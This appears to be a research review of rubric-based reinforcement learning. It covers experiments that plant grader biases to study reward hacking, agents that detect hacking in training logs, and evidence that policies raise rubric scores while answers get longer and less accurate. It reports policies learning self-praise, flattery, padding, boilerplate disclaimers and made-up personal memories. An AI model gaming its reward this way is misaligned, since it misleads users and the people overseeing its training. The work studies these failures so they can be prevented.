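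Physicians on HealthBench agree with each other less than PRBench's experts do. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports agreement of 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians, depending on the theme of the conversation, and 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as grader. The panel's 0.79 to 0.81 is above that range, but the tasks differ, so this doesn't show that the panel is better than physicians. The HealthBench comparison uses 34 general criteria across many conversations, while PRBench's experts wrote criteria for each task and were told to make them objective, which probably makes agreement easier. The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* agreed more than those in HealthBench and less than PRBench's experts.

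Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 physician verdicts. Physicians who marked the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the question was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty had almost no effect (13.4%). Some physicians were more lenient than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation depended on the particular combination of question, answer and criterion.

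A model grader that consistently accepts answers that mention the right topic but don't make the right claim should do more harm in training than disagreements that vary from case to case. Macro-F1 treats both kinds of error the same, so a grader can match the physicians' level of agreement and still be a worse source of reward.

### Planting a known bias in the grader

A real grader has many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy discovers any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting a single known bias. They call their training environment CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. The policy is Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, and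 another copy checks only for the planted feature:

**training reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature**

The researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy begins to raise the bonus in ways that lower the rubric score.

They tested four kinds of bias, each on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts. The wording bias rewards particular words or phrases, such as "empower" in the VerInstruct run and a "feel free" closing in the HealthBench run. The tone bias rewards blessings and other warm closing remarks. The self-praise bias rewards answers that include praise of their own quality, similar to the remarks He and colleagues saw in their training runs. The format bias rewards a fixed three-part structure.

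Wang and colleagues define the start of hacking as the first step at which the bonus adds a noticeable amount to the average reward and the feature appears in a noticeable share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of cut-offs, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the average bonus and from 15% to 30% for the share of answers, and used the starting step that came up most often.

| Training prompts | Planted bias | Hacking begins at step | Range across cut-offs | Odds ratio |
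|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Hacking never began in the other two settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely wrote answers with these features. This is consistent with how GRPO works, because it can't reinforce a feature that none of the sampled answers has.

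An odds ratio above 1 in the last column means that, during the first 60 steps, the feature was more common in good answers (those with a rubric score above 0.5) than in the rest. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy starts exploiting a bias sooner when the feature often accompanies good answers, because ordinary training on the rubric then makes the feature more common too. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and the policy took much longer to start exploiting the grader's bias toward it.

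The pattern is clear in the table but rests on six runs, and the follow-up experiments don't support it well. The researchers repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and state that the pattern held at every bonus size. But with a bonus of 0.3, the wording bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88) and appeared much sooner, at step 133 instead of step 316. The order was also reversed with a bonus of 1.0. These runs use different prompts, so the pattern could still hold within each dataset. How often the untrained policy produces a feature may matter at least as much as whether the feature occurs in good answers.

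Once hacking had begun, most of the features spread quickly. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time with the format, compared with 95% to 100% for the others. A more capable policy would probably manage the format easily, so it may not slow hacking in larger models.

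The planted biases also made the policies worse at the tasks they were training for. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the wording bias raised it to 44.4 and with the tone bias to 43.2. The self-praise bias, which took longest to appear, did the most harm, lowering the score to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, clean training on VerInstruct raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three policies trained with a planted bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3.

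Some of this damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a more general test in which a model judge compares answers. The policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, and the cleanly trained one scored 8.5. The researchers suggest that the judge may favor some of the same features as the biased grader, in which case the test would partly reward the hacking.

CHERRL exaggerates the problem, because its bonus of 0.5 is half of the maximum rubric score, probably far more than a real grader would give for a phrase. The reduced bonus of 0.3 still led to hacking, but later. The researchers didn't test the small biases that real graders are more likely to have. The "clean" score is itself a model's judgement. Two of the researchers checked it on answers from 24 randomly chosen training steps, and their scores differed from the model's by 0.095 on average.

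A bias of this kind would also remain after some changes to the rubric. For example, Rubric Dropout, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes it, leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every step. This wouldn't remove the bonus in CHERRL, which doesn't depend on any criterion.

### Finding the hacking in training logs

Developers who use an ordinary grader see only the total reward. Wang and colleagues therefore built a language-model agent that looks for reward hacking in the training logs. It can read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards from each step and analyse them with Python code, but it doesn't see the bonus. It usually compares early answers with late ones, picks a suspicious feature, and then searches the steps in between to find when that feature began to spread.

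The researchers tested the agent on the six runs that contained hacking. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that reads three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Detector | Total distance from the reference steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 steps | 0 of 6 |
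| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 269 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 274 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 420 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Simple monitor | 217 steps in the three runs it caught | 3 of 6 |
| Simple monitor that also sees the reward | 300 steps in the three runs it caught | 3 of 6 |

The best version was off by 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per log. The format run accounts for 82 of the 120 steps of total error, and the feature spread so gradually in that run that its starting point is uncertain. Claude Code, using the same underlying model, was less accurate, so the agent's tools and search procedure seem to have helped.

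Both versions of the simple monitor missed all three HealthBench runs. They judge each step separately, and a friendly closing line looks harmless in a single medical answer. A detector can catch the problem only by comparing steps and finding that the policy adds the line more and more often.

All six logs contained hacking, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The two settings where the policy never found the bias would have been suitable for testing this, but the paper gives no detector results for them. The agent also read complete logs after training, which is easier than noticing a problem as it develops.

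It sometimes misidentified the cause of a problem even when it got the timing right. In the HealthBench self-praise run, the version based on Qwen3.5-397B got the timing wrong by only one step, but it described the problem as a format template. A developer acting on that description might have penalised headings instead of self-praise.

The planted features are also easier to search for than the errors in the Scale AI study, because they leave a recurring phrase or layout in the answers. An answer that earns full credit for meeting only half of a compound criterion looks like any other incomplete answer. To find that exploitation, a developer would probably still need a better grader to regrade a sample of the answers.

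## Answers that meet the rubric and get worse

A better grader can catch criteria that the training grader credited by mistake, but not an answer that really meets its criteria and is still worse than the one the policy wrote before training. In the second half of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues look for such answers in the medical run with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. The rubrics in that run came from RubricHub, and how models wrote them helps explain what the policy learned.

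### How models wrote the RubricHub rubrics

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pairs about 110,000 prompts with rubrics for medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Its medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria, about four times as many as the medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Models build the rubric in three stages. First, a model receives the question, a reference answer and general principles for good rubrics, such as checking only one thing per criterion. It writes 3 to 25 criteria with weights up to 10, and is instructed to make them hold answers to the reference's standard of rigor, structure and completeness. Next, a model merges rubrics written by different models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. It may merge two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing. Finally, a model compares two high-scoring answers and writes stricter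 criteria that ideally only the better one meets. This keeps the rubric useful for strong policies, whose answers would otherwise meet nearly every criterion.

The full process raised the HealthBench score of a 14-billion-parameter policy to 66.2, from 60.9 with rubrics that one model wrote directly.

Li and colleagues print a 30-item rubric for answering an ankle-surgery patient who asks why their foot turns red when it is on the floor. One item gives 10 points for a list of warning signs, and another gives 9 for nearly the same list. Five items, probably from the last stage, require the exact terms "dependent rubor" and "vasomotor instability", a heading "What to Expect Next", a numbered list of warnings with bold headings, and a closing disclaimer with the words "I am an AI assistant". These five are worth 42 of the 228 points, while addressing the patient's question is worth 9. Only one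 item is entirely about what to avoid. It gives 8 points for not contradicting the surgeon's instructions or encouraging the patient to ignore symptoms. The rubric mentions accuracy only in an item about plain language.

A nurse could explain in a few sentences that blood pools in the foot, that this is common after a cast, and which signs need a doctor. That would be a good answer, but it would lose most of the points.

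Li and colleagues also decided against negative weights. Adding penalties lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, and they attribute the drop to the grader's poor accuracy on negative criteria. But their instructions for writing penalties mostly describe omissions, such as missing cautions or too little detail. Many of the pitfalls that Gunjal and colleagues removed without effect also described omissions. The drop is therefore weak evidence about penalties for false or needless statements.

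During training, the HealthBench scores for accuracy, completeness and communication rose together, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the policy wasn't over-optimising one quality. With an added round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, their 14-billion-parameter policy scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.2. On GPQA-Diamond, where covering more points earns nothing, it scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7. HealthBench's scores all come from itemised criteria, so they could rise together while the answers got worse in ways that no criterion covers.

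### Judging with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three models of the reference panel compare answers from the trained policy and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 medical prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

These percentages are from the paper's text and correspond to 429 and 392 of the 500 prompts. The paper also gives counts without ties, which are 86.3% and 82.2% of the remaining 432 prompts. On 304 of those 432, the judges chose the trained model's answer when they used the rubric and the untrained model's answer when they didn't.

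The judges without the rubric saw each pair in both orders and rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column gives the changes when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench conversations.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
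| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** | **−1.02** | **−0.24** |

No single judge was responsible for the result. Each of the three preferred the untrained model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

Training with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, lowered the overall rating by 2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. (The 0.95 differs slightly from the 1.02 in the table, probably because only GPT-5.4 gave these ratings.) A stronger grader therefore seems to prevent more than half of the decline in medicine and most of it in science. Still, the policy trained on science with the stronger grader won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

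### What earns the points

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the remaining decline comes from what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the grader has to check. Presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Like Gunjal and colleagues, they argue that faults are harder to list in advance than facts.

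The table shows how often the answers met each type of criterion before and after training.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
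| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. They earn points easily because the same sentence about seeing a doctor suits almost any medical question. They carry only 8.4% of the weight but account for about a fifth of the total gain.

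Nearly half the gain came from criteria that require a specific fact, which are harder to meet with stock phrases. The policy did learn to include more of the right content, and the judges without the rubric also rated its answers more complete. But an answer usually loses no points for a false statement about something the rubric doesn't mention, as in the bicarbonate example.

Criteria such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" should have caught some of these errors. But judges using the rubric marked the trained model's answers as meeting these criteria slightly more often, even though judges without the rubric rated the same answers lower for factual correctness. A judge that has to mark about 26 items may not check the answer thoroughly for errors. If so, giving these criteria more weight wouldn't help much until the grading improves.

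### Longer answers and false claims

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. The training recipe in *RubricHub* penalizes long answers, but only starting at 4,096 tokens, roughly three times the length these answers reached.

Suppose 5% of a model's factual claims are false and errors occur independently. An answer with 20 claims contains one false claim on average and has a 64% chance of containing at least one. With 50 claims, the average rises to 2.5 and the chance to 92%. A reader is more likely to come across an error in the longer answer, even though the model's error rate is the same.

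To see whether this happened, Mahmoud and colleagues counted all claims and incorrect claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. Difficult prompts tend to have lower rubric scores and more errors, which could hide a link between the two, so they subtracted each prompt's average from its results to isolate how answers to the same prompt changed.

The share of presence-based criteria met correlated with length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20). Its correlation with the error rate, the share of claims that were incorrect, was almost exactly zero. This fits the explanation that the answers contained more false claims because they made more claims overall. Absence-based criteria had no correlation with length or the number of claims, and a slightly negative one with the number of incorrect claims.

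Subtracting each prompt's average doesn't remove the trend over training. Rubric scores, length and claims all rose over the same eight checkpoints, so they would correlate even if none of them affected the others. Comparing several answers to the same prompt from the same checkpoint would avoid this problem, and GRPO already produces such groups. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

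### How neutral the judges were

Judges without the rubric still had detailed instructions. The scale for factual correctness, for example, gives 7 for no errors, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. A longer answer therefore gets a lower rating even if its error rate is the same. The fall from 4.85 to 4.00 corresponds to roughly one more false claim per answer.

The instructions mention padding under both conciseness and relevance. They also say that an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. That rule is sensible for medical advice, but it matches the expected fault of the trained policy so closely that it probably biased the comparison against it. The judges decided how to weigh the qualities in the overall rating, but only after scoring each one. Nobody tested whether the judges would still prefer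 the untrained model if asked simply which answer was better.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeats the comparison with different models. Its policies are Qwen3-4B trained on RubricHub's medical prompts and on the science prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The judges considered usefulness, relevance, fit to the user's circumstances and verbosity. The table leaves out pairs without a clear winner.

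| Judge without a rubric | Prefers the untrained model: medicine | Prefers the untrained model: science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.7% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine, which supports the result from the Scale AI study. In science, they gave opposite verdicts on the same answers. The choice of judge can decide the result, so removing the rubric doesn't give a neutral measure of quality.

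Neither comparison involved human readers. The closest substitute in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is an appropriateness score, based on general HealthBench criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. One criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, without burying it in text. Training lowered the appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0, while the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1.

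When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. A model still graded the reply against those criteria. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62 out of 1, slightly below the average physician's 0.65, and was lowest on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

### The smaller decline on HealthBench

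In the Scale AI study, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench conversations. The judges without criteria preferred the untrained model in 57% of the 718 conversations without ties. They agreed with judges who had the HealthBench criteria in 58.5% of these conversations, compared with 27.8% on the RubricHub prompts.

HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to absence-based criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to this better balance. The balance may explain why the two ways of judging agreed more often, since criteria that penalise faults can lower the scores of bad answers. But it can't explain the smaller decline in the overall rating, because the policy didn't train on HealthBench's criteria and the judges who gave that rating didn't see them.

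A more likely reason is that answers to HealthBench conversations grew by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the RubricHub prompts. This fits the idea that longer answers cause the damage, although the conversations also differ in other ways. Testing whether a more balanced rubric produces a better policy would require training on one.

### Experiments on the cause

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides more direct evidence than a correlation, because it edits the untrained model's answers and recalculates the reward. In medicine, adding correct and relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points on a 100-point scale. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it. The reward therefore favors adding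 material and barely penalizes omitting the main advice.

They also trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, criteria reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria grouped, with credit only if the whole group is met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
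| One rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The researchers conclude that much of the harm in medicine comes from compensation, which also helped the evasive answer to the bicarbonate question. But even the best reward in the table recovers less than 40% of the lost appropriateness, so there must be other causes.

Their reweighting doesn't rule out the explanation from the Scale AI study, because it hardly changed the balance between criteria for including things and criteria for avoiding them. The reweighting tripled the weight of the critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and gave a negative weight to the 2.6% of criteria that called for needless tests.

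The test of length is also weaker than it looks, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. They were 42% shorter than the answers from the ordinary run, which were four times as long as the untrained model's.

Other studies have added penalties for false statements. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that adding a reward for factual accuracy cut a medical model's rate of refuted statements from 4.68% to 2.45%, while its score on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, fell slightly from 66.2 to 65.1. The model has 235 billion parameters, far more than the other policies here, so the mismatch between rubric scores and factual accuracy isn't limited to small policies.

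In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had the grader mark each criterion as correct, missing or wrong, scored 1, 0 or −1. With ordinary yes-or-no marks, a wrong dose and no dose both score zero. The new marks give the wrong dose a lower score, and the rubric writer doesn't have to predict the mistake. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult HealthBench conversations, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 36.4 when trained with the new marks and 32.7 with yes-or-no marks. Its average over six medical benchmarks was 51.5 with the new marks and 49.3 with yes-or-no marks. The result is only suggestive, because Zhu and colleagues trained one policy per setting and report no count of false claims for this comparison.

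In their results, training with yes-or-no marks also raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 6.3 to 32.7 but lowered the IFEval score from 87.3 to 45.3. Programs check the answers on IFEval, so the drop can't be a model judge's error. The three-way marks didn't fix the drop. Rubrics written by a single model lowered the IFEval score by only 4 to 7 points, so the cause of the larger drop is unclear.

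A clearer test of Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation would be to train several policies with the same prompts, criteria and grader, varying only the weight on absence-based criteria. Multiplying those weights by about ten would make the two kinds of criteria count equally. If a lack of penalties causes the decline, false claims should become rarer and overall ratings should recover as the weight rises.

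If nothing improves, the grader may be unable to find the errors. The researchers would then need to repeat the runs with a grader that checks claims against medical sources. Another set of runs, with answers kept to the untrained model's length, would show how much of the decline comes from length. Each setting would need several training runs, and physicians would have to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

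## Rubric rewards for essays, creative writing and conversation

A rubric for writing has to include qualities such as whether a story is moving or a reply sounds sincere. The grader has to judge these without a source to check against, whereas it could check a drug dose against medical sources. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics of this kind to train Rubicon-preview from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters.

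### Who wrote the rubrics

The researchers, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University in China, collected more than 10,000 rubrics. People wrote some, language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen3-30B-A3B itself) wrote others, and the rest came from people and models working in turns. The researchers don't report how many came from each source or compare policies trained on each, so their results don't show whether model-written rubrics work as well as human ones for writing. They report that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains, whoever wrote them, but give no figures.

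For tasks with fixed constraints, a language model wrote thousands of rubrics. Each pairs a writing task with a short Python program that scores the text. In the printed example, the program gives one point if the text contains the word "education".

The rubrics for creativity and empathy involved more human work. Experts decided which qualities to assess, annotators found examples of them in existing texts, and the researchers generated writing tasks from the examples. The rubrics therefore came before the prompts, and one rubric can apply to many prompts. The printed rubric has three criteria: emotional connection with the user, the value of the ideas and the quality of the composition.

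These criteria are about as general as the four that did worse than prompt-specific ones in the medical experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. Huang and colleagues say they designed their rubrics and tasks so that checking an answer is much easier than producing it. That is true when the grader looks for the word "education", but doubtful when it has to look for "profound insights".

The researchers also describe four changes to the usual weighted sum. A veto sets the whole reward to zero when an answer fails a critical criterion. Diminishing returns limit what an answer can gain by excelling on one criterion. A third change lets criteria affect each other's value, and a fourth widens the gaps between answers that all score highly. The paper gives no formulas for these changes and no comparison of scores with and without them.

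### Training in two stages

Huang and colleagues started with more than 900,000 examples, kept prompts on which the model scored neither very high nor very low before training, and trained on just over 5,000. The first stage covered instruction following, with rewards from programs and fixed rubrics. The second covered creative and social tasks, using reference answers and rubrics that stronger models wrote for individual prompts.

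The two stages are separate because training on either kind of task alone hurt performance on the other. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered the IFEval score by 5.9 points and the score on Collie, another test of writing under constraints, by 6.0. Training only on instruction following lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, by 2.2 points. After both stages, the model scored 1.9 points lower on IFEval than before training, but 4.5 points higher on Collie.

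The researchers say that training on everything at once often hurt overall performance, but they report no scores for such a run. That makes it hard to tell how much the order of the stages helped, and they don't claim that training in stages is a definitive solution.

### Gains on writing and conversation

The table compares the policy with its starting point and with DeepSeek-V3, an older open model with 671 billion parameters.

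| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.82 | 81.89 | 80.10 |
| WritingBench | 75.65 | 80.11 | 74.08 |
| EQ-Bench3 (emotional intelligence) | 73.35 | 79.55 | 75.60 |
| Judgemark v2 (judging writing) | 56.20 | 69.20 | 61.30 |
| IFEval | 83.55 | 81.70 | 81.89 |
| Collie | 35.77 | 40.27 | 42.69 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.68 | 60.79 | 60.92 |
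| **Average** | **65.29** | **70.50** | **68.08** |

The average gain of 5.2 points includes a large gain on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges creative writing, not how well it writes. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points and the lead over DeepSeek-V3 shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.5. Scores on both writing benchmarks still rose by more than 4 points.

Huang and colleagues also say that the policy kept its general abilities, citing a 4.2-point gain on a mathematics competition. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about one more correct answer. They don't discuss the drops on GPQA-Diamond, from 63.0 to 60.4, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 63.8 to 59.4.

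Language models score the answers on both writing benchmarks, so higher scores indicate better writing only if readers would judge the answers similarly. The researchers also had people score answers "at scale", and they acknowledge that the benchmarks did not consistently reflect this feedback. They don't publish the human scores, which would be the best evidence on whether the writing improved, or say who gave them.

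*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) retests Rubicon-preview under a different procedure. It calls rubric rewards promising and says that robust gains depend on how developers build the reward and combine it with other signals.

### What the trained policy wrote

One of the style rubrics describes a "plain narrative", with short, simple sentences, restrained emotion and no clichés. The paper prints answers to the question of when you have felt most alive. The untrained model replies that it doesn't have personal moments as people do, mentions a few common ones and invites the user to share a story. The trained model's answer, titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back", describes a solo trek in the Swiss Alps.

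The paper presents this as less formulaic and more human. It is less like a standard assistant's reply, but it isn't plain. The narrator's body is "a symphony of ache", and the mountain is "a companion in the act of becoming". A grader applying the rubric strictly would mark such sentences down, so either the training grader was lenient about them or the policy had learned only part of the style.

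The answer also presents an invented trek as a memory. In another example, a user asks in Chinese, "Did your parents spoil you?" The policy's reasoning includes statements that it is an AI without real experiences and can make up a story. The answer then describes a father carrying the narrator to school, and only its title suggests that this is fiction. The rubric rewards an authentic voice but omits any criterion about being honest with the user. A developer building a fictional character might want such answers, but they could mislead a user who asks sincerely.

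A third example, a story about a lighthouse keeper, has a simpler flaw. The policy quotes a message from a bottle in English, then says the words are not in English and the keeper doesn't know the script. The untrained model's version doesn't contradict itself in this way. The researchers chose these examples themselves, so they are not a selection of the policy's worst work, but there are too few of them to tell how common such flaws are.

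### Rules against flattery and self-praise

Early in training, the policy learned to exploit particular criteria. Huang et al. looked through answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the tricks into types and wrote a separate rubric to penalize two of them. An answer gets zero if its first sentence praises the user's question or if it contains any self-praise. He et al. found similar self-praise when they trained a model on instruction following.

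The printed instructions count "This is a great question" as praise but not "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field", because the latter isn't about the question. They also cover closing notes that call the answer objective or well organised. The paper describes this check as a deterministic filter, but the printed version is a prompt for a language model, which can make mistakes. A policy could also avoid the praise rule by moving the compliment to the second sentence.

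With an algorithm such as GRPO, giving answers a zero for containing praise has no effect if every answer to a prompt contains praise, so the check works best if developers add it before the model praises users in every answer.

The researchers report that the check reduced sudden jumps in the reward and allowed longer training. They do not report how many answers were flattering or self-praising with and without the check.

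### Kimi K2 as its own grader

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a similar reward for a policy with about a trillion parameters, far more than any other policy discussed so far. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 writes several answers, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing pairs. Moonshot first trained the critic on preferences between answers. Comparing pairs may suit writing, since it matched experts' rankings much better than itemised scores did on the legal tasks in JudgmentBench.

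The critic uses three groups of criteria:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Core | Clear and relevant; fluent and engaging in conversation; objective, without flattery or comments on the conversation itself |
| Prescriptive | No compliment to the user or the question at the start; no explanation of why the answer is good or how it met the request |
| Human-annotated | Criteria that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction |

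The report doesn't say who wrote the first two groups, so it is better evidence about a model grading its own answers than about model-written criteria.

The prescriptive rules target the same two habits as Rubicon-preview's veto but are less strict. Moonshot can make some criteria mandatory, but the critic may still weigh them against its own judgement. An answer that opens with a compliment could win if the critic rates the rest of it highly enough.

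A critic that shares the policy's weaknesses may fail to detect them. To reduce this risk, Moonshot keeps training the critic during reinforcement learning, using the policy's answers to tasks that a program can check. This should help the critic recognise faulty reasoning, but it does little to teach the critic how to judge a poem. *Kimi K2* reports no comparison between the critic and human readers. Moonshot also cuts off and penalises answers that exceed a length limit for their type of task, which should restrain the growth in length that the medical policies showed.

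On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, where a language model is the judge, Kimi K2 won 85.0% of its comparisons and Claude Opus 4 won 68.5%. On the benchmark's hard general prompts, Claude Opus 4 led 59.7% to 54.5%. Kimi K2's large lead in creative writing is consistent with the rubric reward having helped, but the report gives no results for Kimi K2 without that reward, and the judge may favor the same kind of writing as the critic. Kimi K2 also ranked fifth on a public leaderboard after more than 3,000 blind votes by people, but those votes covered prompts of all kinds.

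### Answers that sound too certain

Moonshot acknowledges that these rules may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. According to *Kimi K2*, the prescriptive rules penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the core criteria reward a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation.

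The two printed rules cover only compliments and self-justification. Either the full list is longer, or the critic applies the ban on self-justification to any comment an answer makes about itself. The second would be another case of a grader reading a criterion too loosely, this time to the answer's disadvantage.

The policies trained on RubricHub's medical prompts had the opposite incentive, because adding a disclaimer was one of the easiest ways to earn points. Neither reward depends on whether the answer is uncertain. A user asking for a film recommendation doesn't need a warning, but one asking whether to leave a job may need to hear that the answer depends on things the model doesn't know. Moonshot suggests that later versions could handle uncertainty in more detail, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

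The 2025 rules may no longer describe how Moonshot trains its models. The company has since published reports on two newer models, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, which *PACE* (2026) and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) cite.

### What a writing rubric measured in Korean essays

Neither Moonshot nor Huang and colleagues report how professional writers judge their models' work. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trains policies on RubricHub's writing and dialogue prompts, but there is no writing equivalent of the physician-written criteria that revealed the decline in medicine. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) looks more closely at how people apply a writing rubric, although its readers were undergraduates and it trained no policy.

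Three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points. School students wrote six of the essays, and GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 wrote six each after being told to write at an elementary-, middle- or high-school level. On average, the models' essays scored 18.35 points higher than the school students'.

| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models |
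|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 |
| Suitable formal register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 |
| Paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 |
| Sentence construction | 10 | 7.00 | 9.15 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 |
| Creative wording | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| **All 16 criteria** | **100** | **53.44** | **71.79** |

Spelling and register account for 44.7% of the gap. The readers gave the model essays full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70 of them. The students did best on natural phrasing and creative content, and tied with Qwen2 for first place on creative wording.

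The weights reflect the judgment of the readers and researchers, who adapted an official Korean framework and raised expression's share from 10 of 45 points to half. The models still came out ahead under other weightings, though the size of the gap changed.

The rubric also has no criterion for whether an essay suits its school level. The students' average score rose from 42.5 in elementary school to 64.0 in high school, while the models averaged 67.3, 75.5 and 72.6 at the three levels. As a training reward, this rubric would favour a polished essay even if the user asked for one a ten-year-old could have written.

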